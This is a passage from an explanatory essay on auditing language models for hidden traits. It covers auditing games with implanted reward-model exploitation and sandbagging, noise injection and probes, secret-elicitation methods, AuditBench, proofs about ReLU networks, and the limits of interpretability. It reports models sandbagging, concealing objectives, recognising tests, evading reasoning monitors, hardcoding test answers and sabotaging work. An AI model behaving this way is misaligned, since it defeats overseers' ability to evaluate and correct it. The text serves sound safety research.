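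Comparing a model with similar models provides a further check. If a model does much worse at one kind of task than its other results suggest it should, the test may be flawed or the model may not be cooperating fully. Such a gap made the company suspicious of GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores. The check is less reassuring when every comparable model fails. All the leading models on the official leaderboard had been stuck on the first level of that game, at least partly because of the set-up.

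How much evidence we need also depends on what we fear. If the worry is that criminals will misuse a model, testers only have to show that criminals couldn't elicit the ability, even if the model has it. Barnett and Thiergart think testers could do this in principle, if they were better at elicitation than the attackers. It would help to give testers advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, though that advantage disappears if somebody steals or publishes the weights. But in 2024 Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that evaluations were still missing important threats. If the worry is what a model might do by itself, being better at elicitation than any attacker isn't enough, because the model might use abilities that no person had managed to elicit.

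Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes a passage in which OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A model can recognise a test without sandbagging, just as most people who know they are sitting an exam still do their best. But testers can no longer assume that the model is cooperating on the grounds that it can't tell when it is being tested.

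Monitors can still provide some evidence. Chloe Li and colleagues, whose results Mahran also reports, told models to underperform and had another model check their reasoning and answers. This monitor approved 2–6% of the attempts that lowered the score when the models had not been told about it, and 16–36% when they had. If it almost always approves honest work, its approval of a model that has been told about it should reduce the odds of sandbagging by a factor of about three to six. That is useful, but not enough to reassure someone who already thought sandbagging likely.

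Testers who have a model's weights can also look for a hidden ability by adding random noise to them. Cameron Tice and colleagues tried this on several models. Honest models did worse as the noise increased, as expected. Models instructed to underperform often did better, and the improvement was statistically significant in all 17 combinations of model and test. Such an improvement is a good reason to suspect a hidden ability. A lack of improvement is weaker evidence that there is none, because on a hard task the noise may destroy the ability before it disturbs whatever was suppressing it.

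## Have auditors found more when they could look inside a model?

To test whether access to a model's internals helps auditors, researchers need a model that hides something they already know about. With an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether an auditor who finds nothing has missed something or there was nothing to find.

Researchers therefore run auditing games. A "red team" trains a model to have a hidden trait, and a "blue team" tries to discover what it is. Food-safety authorities check laboratories in a similar way, by sending them samples that contain a known contaminant. If blue teams get different kinds of access to the model, researchers can also learn which kinds are useful.

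### A hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), describes a game of this kind. Companies often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Reward models have biases, so a language model can learn to write whatever scores well, whether or not it helps anyone. The red team trained a model to exploit 52 supposed biases and not to reveal this. For example, it would add a country's population in brackets or finish an answer by recommending a film.

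Four teams investigated the model, and three found its hidden objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) explains that the successful teams had the model's weights and training data, whereas the fourth could only send the model inputs and read its outputs. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025), success depended heavily on samples of the training data. Reading training data is different from working out what the weights do. Because the fourth team had neither the data nor the weights, the game doesn't show how it would have done with the weights alone.

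People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that played it many times. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools succeeded 13% of the time. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Both the data search and the interpretability tools were key to winning. In one run, an agent guessed from the model's internal activity that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with it. The researchers had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse in an unfamiliar one.

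Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, give a reason internals might help with this trait. They rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public, and several simple black-box methods failed to uncover its objective. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into "features", which researchers try to label by looking at the texts that activate them. One feature was active when the model quoted a population, wrote needless decimal places, recommended a film or urged people to vote.

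Someone reading only the answers would probably take these for unrelated quirks, but the shared feature suggests a common cause. In the original Llama model, however, the same feature was active on text about chemistry and machine learning. The researchers did not run a game with the new model, so they do not know whether the feature would have led auditors to the objective.

### Which models are sandbagging?

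Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the auditors' task harder by including benign models. Of the red team's five models, Cedar sandbagged on many tasks, Oak sandbagged only on hacking challenges, and Baobab, Maple and Yew were benign. Some of the five also had odd but harmless behaviours. The auditors estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging, and a verdict counted as correct if the estimate was at least 90% for a sandbagger or at most 50% for a benign model.

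The auditors had 160 person-hours for the first phase. They read transcripts, tried many prompts and used probes trained to distinguish a model's activations when it was told to be honest from those when it was told to be dishonest. They classified only Oak correctly. They thought each benign model was more than 90% likely to be sandbagging, and reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

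The probes had pointed to Cedar, which scored high for deception on many tasks and did so more consistently than any other model. But the auditors gave this little weight because they could not tell what the probes were responding to. They had good reason to be careful, since the probes also reacted to some of the harmless habits, and the main probe for Oak failed the auditors' own checks. Maple's scores looked suspicious too, but only because the auditors had compared them with too narrow a set of ordinary conversations.

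The auditors made even stranger mistakes when they read transcripts. They had a small model, known to be benign, for comparison. Yew was a copy of that model with extra layers that did nothing, but they put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%. They had expected a more capable model, so they found its ordinary mistakes suspicious.

In the second phase the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They trained a model on one correct solution to a test problem and checked whether its score jumped. Cedar improved so much on so many tasks that they identified it with confidence. They also cleared Maple, but they changed their minds about Oak and finished with two of the five right. They ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking challenge. When the researchers did this after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

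This kind of training brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models, but it was less reliable at detecting them, because Baobab, which was not sandbagging, also improved by 10 points on difficult science questions. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, developers train models on the tested tasks to remove any sandbagging, even if they can't tell whether there was any. In the longer term, they want research on making this training reliable and on improving detection. They warn that models that sandbag for reasons of their own might be harder to correct than theirs. The method requires being able to change a model's weights, but not understanding them.

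After the game, the researchers also tried adding noise to the weights, which had exposed hidden abilities in experiments by Tice and colleagues. Cedar and Oak's best score with noise averaged 1.09 times their normal score where they were sandbagging, compared with 1.04 times where they were performing well. The difference was statistically significant but inconsistent, so it would have been hard to use during the game.

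Auditors can do well without inside access if a model makes little effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, but did not train them to conceal it. They mixed these with two benign versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher given two hours to study the results classified all five models correctly.

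By itself, the automated auditor flagged only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts from the other two contained clear sabotage, and even statements that the model intended it, but the auditor lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations. The outputs were therefore enough to identify both models without access to the weights.

### Guessing a secret

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for uncovering three kinds of secret. One group of models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. Another model followed a coded instruction in its prompt. A third group knew the user's gender but denied knowing it. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret from each method's results. The researchers tested each kind of secret on at least 1,000 of the models' answers.

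When the auditor asked about the secret directly, the best methods were black-box ones. In one, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and the model continues. In another, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. The auditor succeeded with these methods more than 90% of the time on the coded instruction and the user's gender, but hardly any method worked on the secret word.

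The white-box methods usually helped, but less. They included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which shows which words a model would be likely to produce if it stopped partway through its layers. These methods did comparatively badly on direct questions because a model can refuse to answer without using its secret. Its activations may then contain no trace of the secret, even though it is still stored somewhere in the weights. Recording activations is therefore another way of observing what a model does with particular inputs, and it can miss anything the model doesn't use when processing them.

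Two months later, *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) improved on the white-box results. An Activation Oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. It was trained on about a million examples, none from models with implanted secrets. It identified the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method, and the coded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

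The oracle matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three kinds of secret. On the third, the coded instruction, its 59% was well below the black-box result. In a separate test, the oracle received the differences between a model's activations before and after further training. It often identified the subject of the training, such as risky financial advice, and did slightly better than black-box approaches. Karvonen and colleagues warn that its guesses are often wrong and that it does not indicate which ones are uncertain.

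### When a tool works but the auditor doesn't benefit

The largest comparison is *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring one country's interests. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, more than 11,000 investigations in total. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

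With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best sets of tools were all black-box. A helper model wrote many varied prompts, ran them and gave the agent the results, which raised success rates to between 51.6% and 58.0%. The same techniques without the helper were no better than chat. White-box tools helped with some groups of models and made the agent slightly worse with others. With the worst tool, which altered a model's activations to make it more honest, the agent succeeded only 22.3% of the time. The altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

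White-box tools made a large difference in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing particular laws. The agent discovered this by chatting in one of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, it noticed features related to regulation, asked about them and succeeded eight times. An Activation Oracle raised this to 14, and two of the black-box tools with a helper raised it to 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this trait, but when the helper had the model write users' messages, many of these imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then found the trait in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on the version of the model.

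Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal good evidence without helping the agent. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of programming competitions, a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The agent also misread black-box evidence. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and an automated report described this, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

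A developer who tests a tool by checking whether its output contains the answer may therefore overestimate how much it will help an audit. Better agents may make better use of that output, but Taylor and colleagues' human auditors also did not use correct evidence from the probes.

### What extra access adds

Most of these studies changed several things at once. Goyal and colleagues separated the effect of internal access from the effects of data quantity and detector size. In one experiment, they trained probes to detect when four language models were lying on instruction. A probe's score was the chance that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5. Probes trained on 3,000 example conversations without activations scored 0.90 on average. Given activations from one layer, they averaged 0.92 with 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000.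 Adding more layers improved the score very little.

Access to internals was less valuable for other questions. When auditors estimated how differently a simple classifier treated two groups, querying it more helped more than seeing its internals. This makes sense because the gap between the groups is a difference in the classifier's outputs.

The lie detectors also did worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies. With full access and all the data, their average score was 0.99 on the kind used in training but only 0.67 on other kinds. On one kind, it was close to 0.5 for two of the models. Training the detectors on more examples of the original kind often made these results slightly worse. Patterns in a model's activations, like patterns in its behaviour, can fail to hold in new cases.

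The percentages in the table are success rates. They can be compared only within a row, because the studies used different auditors and different standards of success.

| Hidden trait | With inputs and outputs only | With deeper access |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a reward model's biases | the one team failed | all three teams succeeded, with training data as well |
| Sandbagging | not tested separately in the main game | 1 of 5 models right with probes, 2 of 5 after further training |
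| Open sabotage | 5 of 5 models right | not tested |
| Secret word | mostly unsuccessful | 4% with earlier methods, 21% with an Activation Oracle |
| Coded instruction | over 90% | 52% with earlier methods, 59% with an Activation Oracle |
| User's gender | over 90% | lower with earlier methods, at least as high with an Activation Oracle |
| Fourteen different behaviours | 35.5% with chat, up to 58.0% with a helper model | 22.3% with the worst tool, under 51.6% with the best |
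| Lying on instruction (0.5 is chance) | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The methods in the middle column go beyond asking the model questions. Some involve writing the beginning of the model's reply or having the model write the user's next message, which users of a chat service normally can't do. Auditors may therefore need special permission from the developer to use the best black-box methods, even if they never see the weights.

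### Would a naturally acquired trait be as easy to find?

The red teams implanted these traits, usually by briefly giving a finished model further training on one subject. Such training can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations. In an early version of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word models only on material related to the secret, and white-box methods worked unrealistically well. When they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, the advantage disappeared. A trait that developed gradually over months of ordinary training might be spread more widely through the network and be even harder to find.

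Implanted traits could also make black-box methods look worse than they are. A model with a naturally acquired fault may have had no training to deny it, and might reveal it as readily as the saboteurs did. We don't know which of these effects is larger. *AuditBench* used different training methods partly for this reason, and success rates averaged 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. Nobody knows which group is most like a future model with an unintended fault.

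Anthropic also used its agents while auditing Claude Opus 4. One agent held hundreds of conversations with the model and found several unusual behaviours that nobody had implanted. Talking to a model can therefore reveal traits that come from ordinary training, but we don't know what share of those traits the agent found, because there was no complete list to check against.

Auditors in these games know that somebody has probably hidden something, which they might not know in practice. Cywiński and colleagues even told their auditor what kind of secret to look for, and an auditor that guessed the user's gender at random would be right half the time. Hints can make a large difference. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), black-box methods never detected a model's hidden loyalty when auditors knew only that it might have one. Once auditors knew whom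 the model favoured, the best method succeeded in 17% of attempts.

Expecting to find something can also cause false alarms, as it did with Yew. How much false alarms matter depends on how common hidden traits are. Suppose a method flags 90% of models that have a hidden trait and 10% of those that do not. In a game where half the models have a hidden trait, a flagged model has a 90% chance of having one. If only one model in a hundred has a hidden trait, that chance falls to about 8%.

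## Does having all of a network's weights make predictions about it certain?

The auditors with white-box access had every number in the model, but their verdicts were still only probable. Nobody in Locke's time, including his goldsmith, knew gold's inner constitution, whereas a developer has the network's complete constitution stored on a disk. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the study of neural networks a "strange science" because researchers know every weight exactly and can repeat any experiment perfectly, yet still don't understand the whole system.

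Locke also asked for the laws that connect a constitution with behaviour, and for a description of the surroundings. A network's laws are just rules of arithmetic, such as multiplying, adding and turning negative numbers into zero. Hume thought we could learn causal laws only from experience, but he didn't think that about arithmetic. So in this respect a network is more like Locke's triangle than like his gold. The weights settle what the output will be for every input, and anyone who could work out the consequences would not need to test them. (The computer that runs the network is a physical object, and a faulty chip can get the arithmetic wrong.)

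Running a network derives its output from the weights, but only for one prompt at a time. To be certain that the network never does something, developers need a proof from the weights that covers every input, and they don't have one.

### One proof for many inputs

Imagine a network whose input is any number *x* between −1 and 1. One neuron receives *x* and another receives −*x*. Each turns negative numbers into zero, and the network adds the two results. We can prove that the output is never more than 1, even though there are infinitely many inputs:

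1. If *x* is zero or more, the first neuron produces *x* and the second produces 0. The output is *x*, which is at most 1.
2. If *x* is negative, the first neuron produces 0 and the second produces −*x*. The output is −*x*, which is also at most 1.

Neurons like these are called rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each one is either active and passes on the number it receives, or inactive and produces zero. Once we know which ones are active, the rest is simple algebra. But each extra neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2<sup>300</sup> cases, or about 10<sup>90</sup>.

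According to *Reluplex* (2017), checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves every problem of this kind quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Particular networks can still be manageable. The Reluplex program first solves the rest of the problem without deciding which neurons are active. The solution often shows that a neuron can only be in one state, which leaves fewer cases to check. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes using the program on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Researchers proved several properties, including that small changes to certain inputs would not change the system's advice.

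The researchers could write those properties as simple conditions on the networks' inputs and outputs. Doing this for "never helps anyone build a weapon" is much harder, because somebody would have to define help mathematically. If they used a second AI model to recognise it, the proof would cover only what that model classifies as help. The claim may also be false unless the inputs are limited, because a user could supply dangerous instructions and get the model to repeat them.

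### Finding the largest of four numbers

A proof can be much shorter if it uses an explanation of how the network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) showed this with small transformers, the kind of network used in most language models. Each network received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to give the largest. The researchers trained 151 networks from different random starting points, and on average they were right for 99.92% of inputs.

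A transformer divides its "attention" among the items in its input. In these networks, each number got about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one lower. If the input is 5, 9, 12, 3, the 12 gets about 98% of the attention. The network then copies what it attends to, so it answers 12. Even in a close case such as 11, 11, 11, 12, the 12 gets about 53%.

The obvious way to prove how accurate a network with 64<sup>4</sup> (about 16.8 million) possible inputs is would be to run it on all of them. This requires about 140 trillion arithmetic operations but no knowledge of how the network works.

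Gross and colleagues found a shorter proof that depends on how attention works. Attention produces a weighted average, so in the input 20, 7, 50, 31, the effect of having both a 20 and a 7 lies between the effects of having only one or the other, as in 20, 20, 50, 31 and 7, 7, 50, 31. They proved that if a network is right on all the simpler inputs of this kind, it must be right on the mixed one. Describing a simpler input takes only its largest number, its last number, one other number and their arrangement. There are about 87,000 combinations of those three numbers, and the researchers saved more work by assuming the worst case for the arrangement.

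They shortened the proof further by using more of the explanation, such as the fact that how much attention a number receives hardly depends on which number comes last. The guarantees in the table are averages over the 151 networks.

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
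| Use more of the explanation, with careful limits on what it leaves out | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use simple approximations, with crude limits on what they leave out | 2 million | 0.0003% |

Checking the simpler inputs takes about four million times less work than running every input. It proves that a network is right on at least 95% of inputs, without running most of them, but doesn't show whether the network is right on the rest. The saving would be greater for longer inputs. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be about 10<sup>18</sup> inputs, but by the researchers' formula this proof would take only about six times as much work as it does with four.

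The guarantees get weaker because each network also contains small irregularities that the researchers could not explain. These seem to do little harm in practice, and when the researchers removed one group of them, the average accuracy hardly changed. But a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst way. If ten independent errors each push a result up or down by 1, they typically add up to about 3, but they could add up to 10. In one proof, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

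Proofs of the same length tended to give stronger guarantees for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, therefore recommends using such proofs to grade explanations. This test is demanding because an explanation can sound convincing without supporting any useful guarantee.

These networks had only about 8,300 weights each, whereas large language models have billions. Even smaller networks are difficult to understand fully. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, as test cases. It includes many networks that nobody has fully explained. The largest one that ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 weights.

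### Estimating without samples

The Alignment Research Center is also trying to avoid the worst-case assumptions that weaken proofs. Its researchers want to estimate what a network does from its weights rather than prove it. The center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of why this could help. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then one in 10<sup>18</sup>, so testers would need roughly 10<sup>18</sup> random inputs to measure it. If they know about the three conditions, they can measure each one separately, using about three million inputs in total.

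ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, an assumption close to the one Hume challenged in his argument about induction. Suppose a program takes 30 bits as input, so it has about a billion possible inputs, and it outputs 1 on all hundred that we try. Laplace's rule gives a 99% chance that the next output will also be 1. A mechanistic estimator that initially put the program's average output at 0 would raise that estimate to only a hundred in a billion, because the tests cover just those hundred inputs. The estimate could rise to 1 only if someone explained why the output is always 1.

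Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated the average output of networks with random weights, as they are before training. A single neuron shows the basic idea. Suppose it receives two independent random inputs over connections with weights 3 and 4, and each input follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their weighted sum then follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(3<sup>2</sup> + 4<sup>2</sup>) = 5. If the neuron turns negative sums into zero, its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. This calculation doesn't require running the neuron, whereas random sampling would take about 85,000 runs to get a typical error of 0.01.

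In later layers the activations are not independent and don't follow exact bell curves, so the method adds a series of corrections. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and small enough errors, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor that grows with the width of the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was roughly 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

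The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computing as 5,695 random samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Most sets of 5,695 samples would not include such an event even once. For this kind of network, then, knowing the weights can help a great deal with the cases that behavioural tests tend to miss.

But these estimates are not proofs, and the method relies on the weights being random. Training adds structure that the corrections may not capture. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The next step is to keep the estimate accurate as training changes the weights, which the paper says will probably be much harder.

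There may also be a limit to what anyone can learn from finished weights. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* points out that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no practical analysis of its code would reveal more than its inputs and outputs do. If someone scrambled a network this way, a developer who had every weight could learn no more about it than an outside tester could. Ordinary training may never produce such a network, but ARC hopes to avoid the problem by recording a network's structure as it forms during training.

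### Are labelled features a new nominal essence?

Most research on large models aims to explain them partially, using labelled features such as those that auditors found with sparse autoencoders. A label might be "Golden Gate Bridge" or "deception".

Someone could object that Locke's problem recurs inside the model. Goldsmiths listed the qualities they had observed in gold, and researchers list the texts they have seen activate a feature. Each list is a nominal essence, and we still don't know what will happen in other cases.

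Suppose an auditor wants to be certain that a model never deceives anyone while its "deception feature" is inactive. The auditor faces a version of Locke's dilemma about gold. If "deception feature" means a particular pattern of activations, the auditor can tell exactly when it is active, but the definition doesn't connect it with deception. If the term means whatever is active whenever the model deceives someone, the claim is true by definition, but the auditor doesn't know that the particular pattern is the deception feature.

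Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a practical reason to take the objection seriously, which is that researchers often read features off a replacement network that only approximates part of the original model. In their opening example, the features active on a sentence about culturing a pathogen suggest that an auditor should block the request. Replacing a word with a synonym changes the main features to ones about workplace culture, and the same auditor would let the request through.

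Tests of replacement networks for five families of models compared the 20 strongest features before and after a paraphrase. With one kind of replacement network, when one word was replaced with a synonym, the overlap in the worst layer of GPT-2 was equivalent to keeping about 8 or 9 of the 20 features. For Gemma 2, a newer model, it was equivalent to keeping about 15. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, GPT-2 kept only about two.

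Some of these changes may reflect real changes in the model. Even the one-word replacements changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word 21% of the time, so we shouldn't expect all its features to stay the same. The results show that a label is a poor basis for predicting what happens after a paraphrase, but they don't show how much of the instability comes from the replacement network.

A description of a model's inside can be more than a list of observations, and the objection goes too far if it denies this. Locke had no way to trace gold's colour to its particles, but a feature is a calculation on known numbers, so researchers can change it and compute the effect on the output. Researchers first noticed "attention grows with size" as a pattern in the networks that found the largest number. It became part of a proof once they had put a limit on the effect of everything it left out.

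Ladner and Althoff try to set a similar limit for features. They calculate a guaranteed maximum difference between a replacement network and the part of the model it stands for, over a range of inputs that includes many paraphrases. They retrained one of GPT-2's replacement networks to lower this maximum, which reduced it by about 90%. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that the feature would survive every input in the range. Their software also can't yet follow a set of inputs through a whole language model, so they check each layer separately. An auditor who used these features would still be making a probable inference.

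### Could several explanations fit the same network?

Suppose a network has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1. One ReLU receives *a* + *b* and another receives *a* + *b* − 1. The output is the first ReLU's activation minus twice the second's, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise.

We could describe the network as adding up the 1s and subtracting two if there are two, or as computing whether at least one input is 1 and subtracting one if both are. Both descriptions fit the weights exactly, because the difference between the two neurons' activations is 1 whenever at least one input is 1.

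Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a single ideal explanation, which describes its actual calculations. They hold that a faithful explanation must match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs, which would rule out explaining this network as a list of four memorised answers. Williams and colleagues think the best way to divide up a mechanism depends on the purpose, and they reject the search for "one true decomposition". Maxime Méloux and colleagues reported in 2025 that several different explanations could pass the usual tests, even for tiny networks trained on logical functions.

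We often don't need to know which explanation of a network is right to predict its output. Both descriptions of the two-neuron network, for example, imply the same output for all four inputs. Predictions are less reliable when explanations are incomplete, because two incomplete explanations can agree on every test and disagree about a new case. For a prediction to be certain, the explanation behind it must account for everything that could change the answer, but it doesn't have to be the only explanation that does.

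### What a probe can miss

Mahran points out that a probe of a model's activations can't prove something is absent if it gives the same reading whether or not that thing is there. For example, a probe that reads only the first of two activations gives the same reading for (2, 5) and (2, −5). If the model has a hidden ability in only one of these states, the reading can't show whether the ability is present.

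This can happen even without deception. Many probes calculate one weighted sum of the activations in a layer. If the layer has 4,096 activations, they can vary in 4,095 independent ways without changing that sum. A second probe helps only if it can distinguish some states that the first can't.

The differences the probe doesn't detect would be harmless if they also had no effect on the rest of the model. We could try to prove this from the weights, since they determine how the later layers respond. But researchers have so far managed that kind of proof only for much smaller networks.

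### Is partial understanding reliable enough?

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wanted developers to be able to examine models internally before releasing them, because a deceptive model might behave well whenever anyone was checking. Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, reports that he predicted an "MRI for AI" would be possible in five to ten years and warned that AI might advance faster than that.

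The following month, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was more doubtful in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Nanda argued that current tools make too many errors, and that researchers who find no sign of deception can't easily tell whether they have missed something. But Nanda thought behavioural tests were unreliable too, and recommended using both.

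Amodei and Nanda disagree less than their titles suggest, since Amodei hoped for a high chance of finding problems, not a guarantee. Nanda's doubts still look reasonable given the mixed results from auditing games. But an unreliable internal check can be useful if it tends to fail on different models from the behavioural tests. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and an internal check misses 30%. If the failures are independent, only 6% of dangerous models will get past both. If the internal check also misses every model that the behavioural tests miss, the figure rises to 20%.

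Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability. For example, an auditor might find a mechanism that explains nearly all of a model's refusals and stop looking, missing a different mechanism that a secret password activates. Barez and colleagues also consider it an open question when mechanistic understanding is necessary. Such understanding seems most useful when two plausible mechanisms would produce the same results in every test we can practically run but would behave differently in use.

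Better behavioural tests can sometimes distinguish between agents that get the same score. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, describe two AI agents that each fix a bug so that a program passes all its tests. One found the general fault, while the other only wrote in the answers that the tests expect. Anyone who reads the code changes can see the difference. Cherep and colleagues accept that studying a model's internals can provide strong evidence about causes, but doubt that researchers can easily turn this evidence into descriptions of what an agent will do across many environments. They recommend combining behavioural tests with the study of internals.

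An agent's actions also depend on the websites it visits and the people it deals with, and its weights don't determine what those will be. ARC's researchers accept this limit even for their own estimates. To predict how often a model will fail in use, they would still have to learn from experience how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice.
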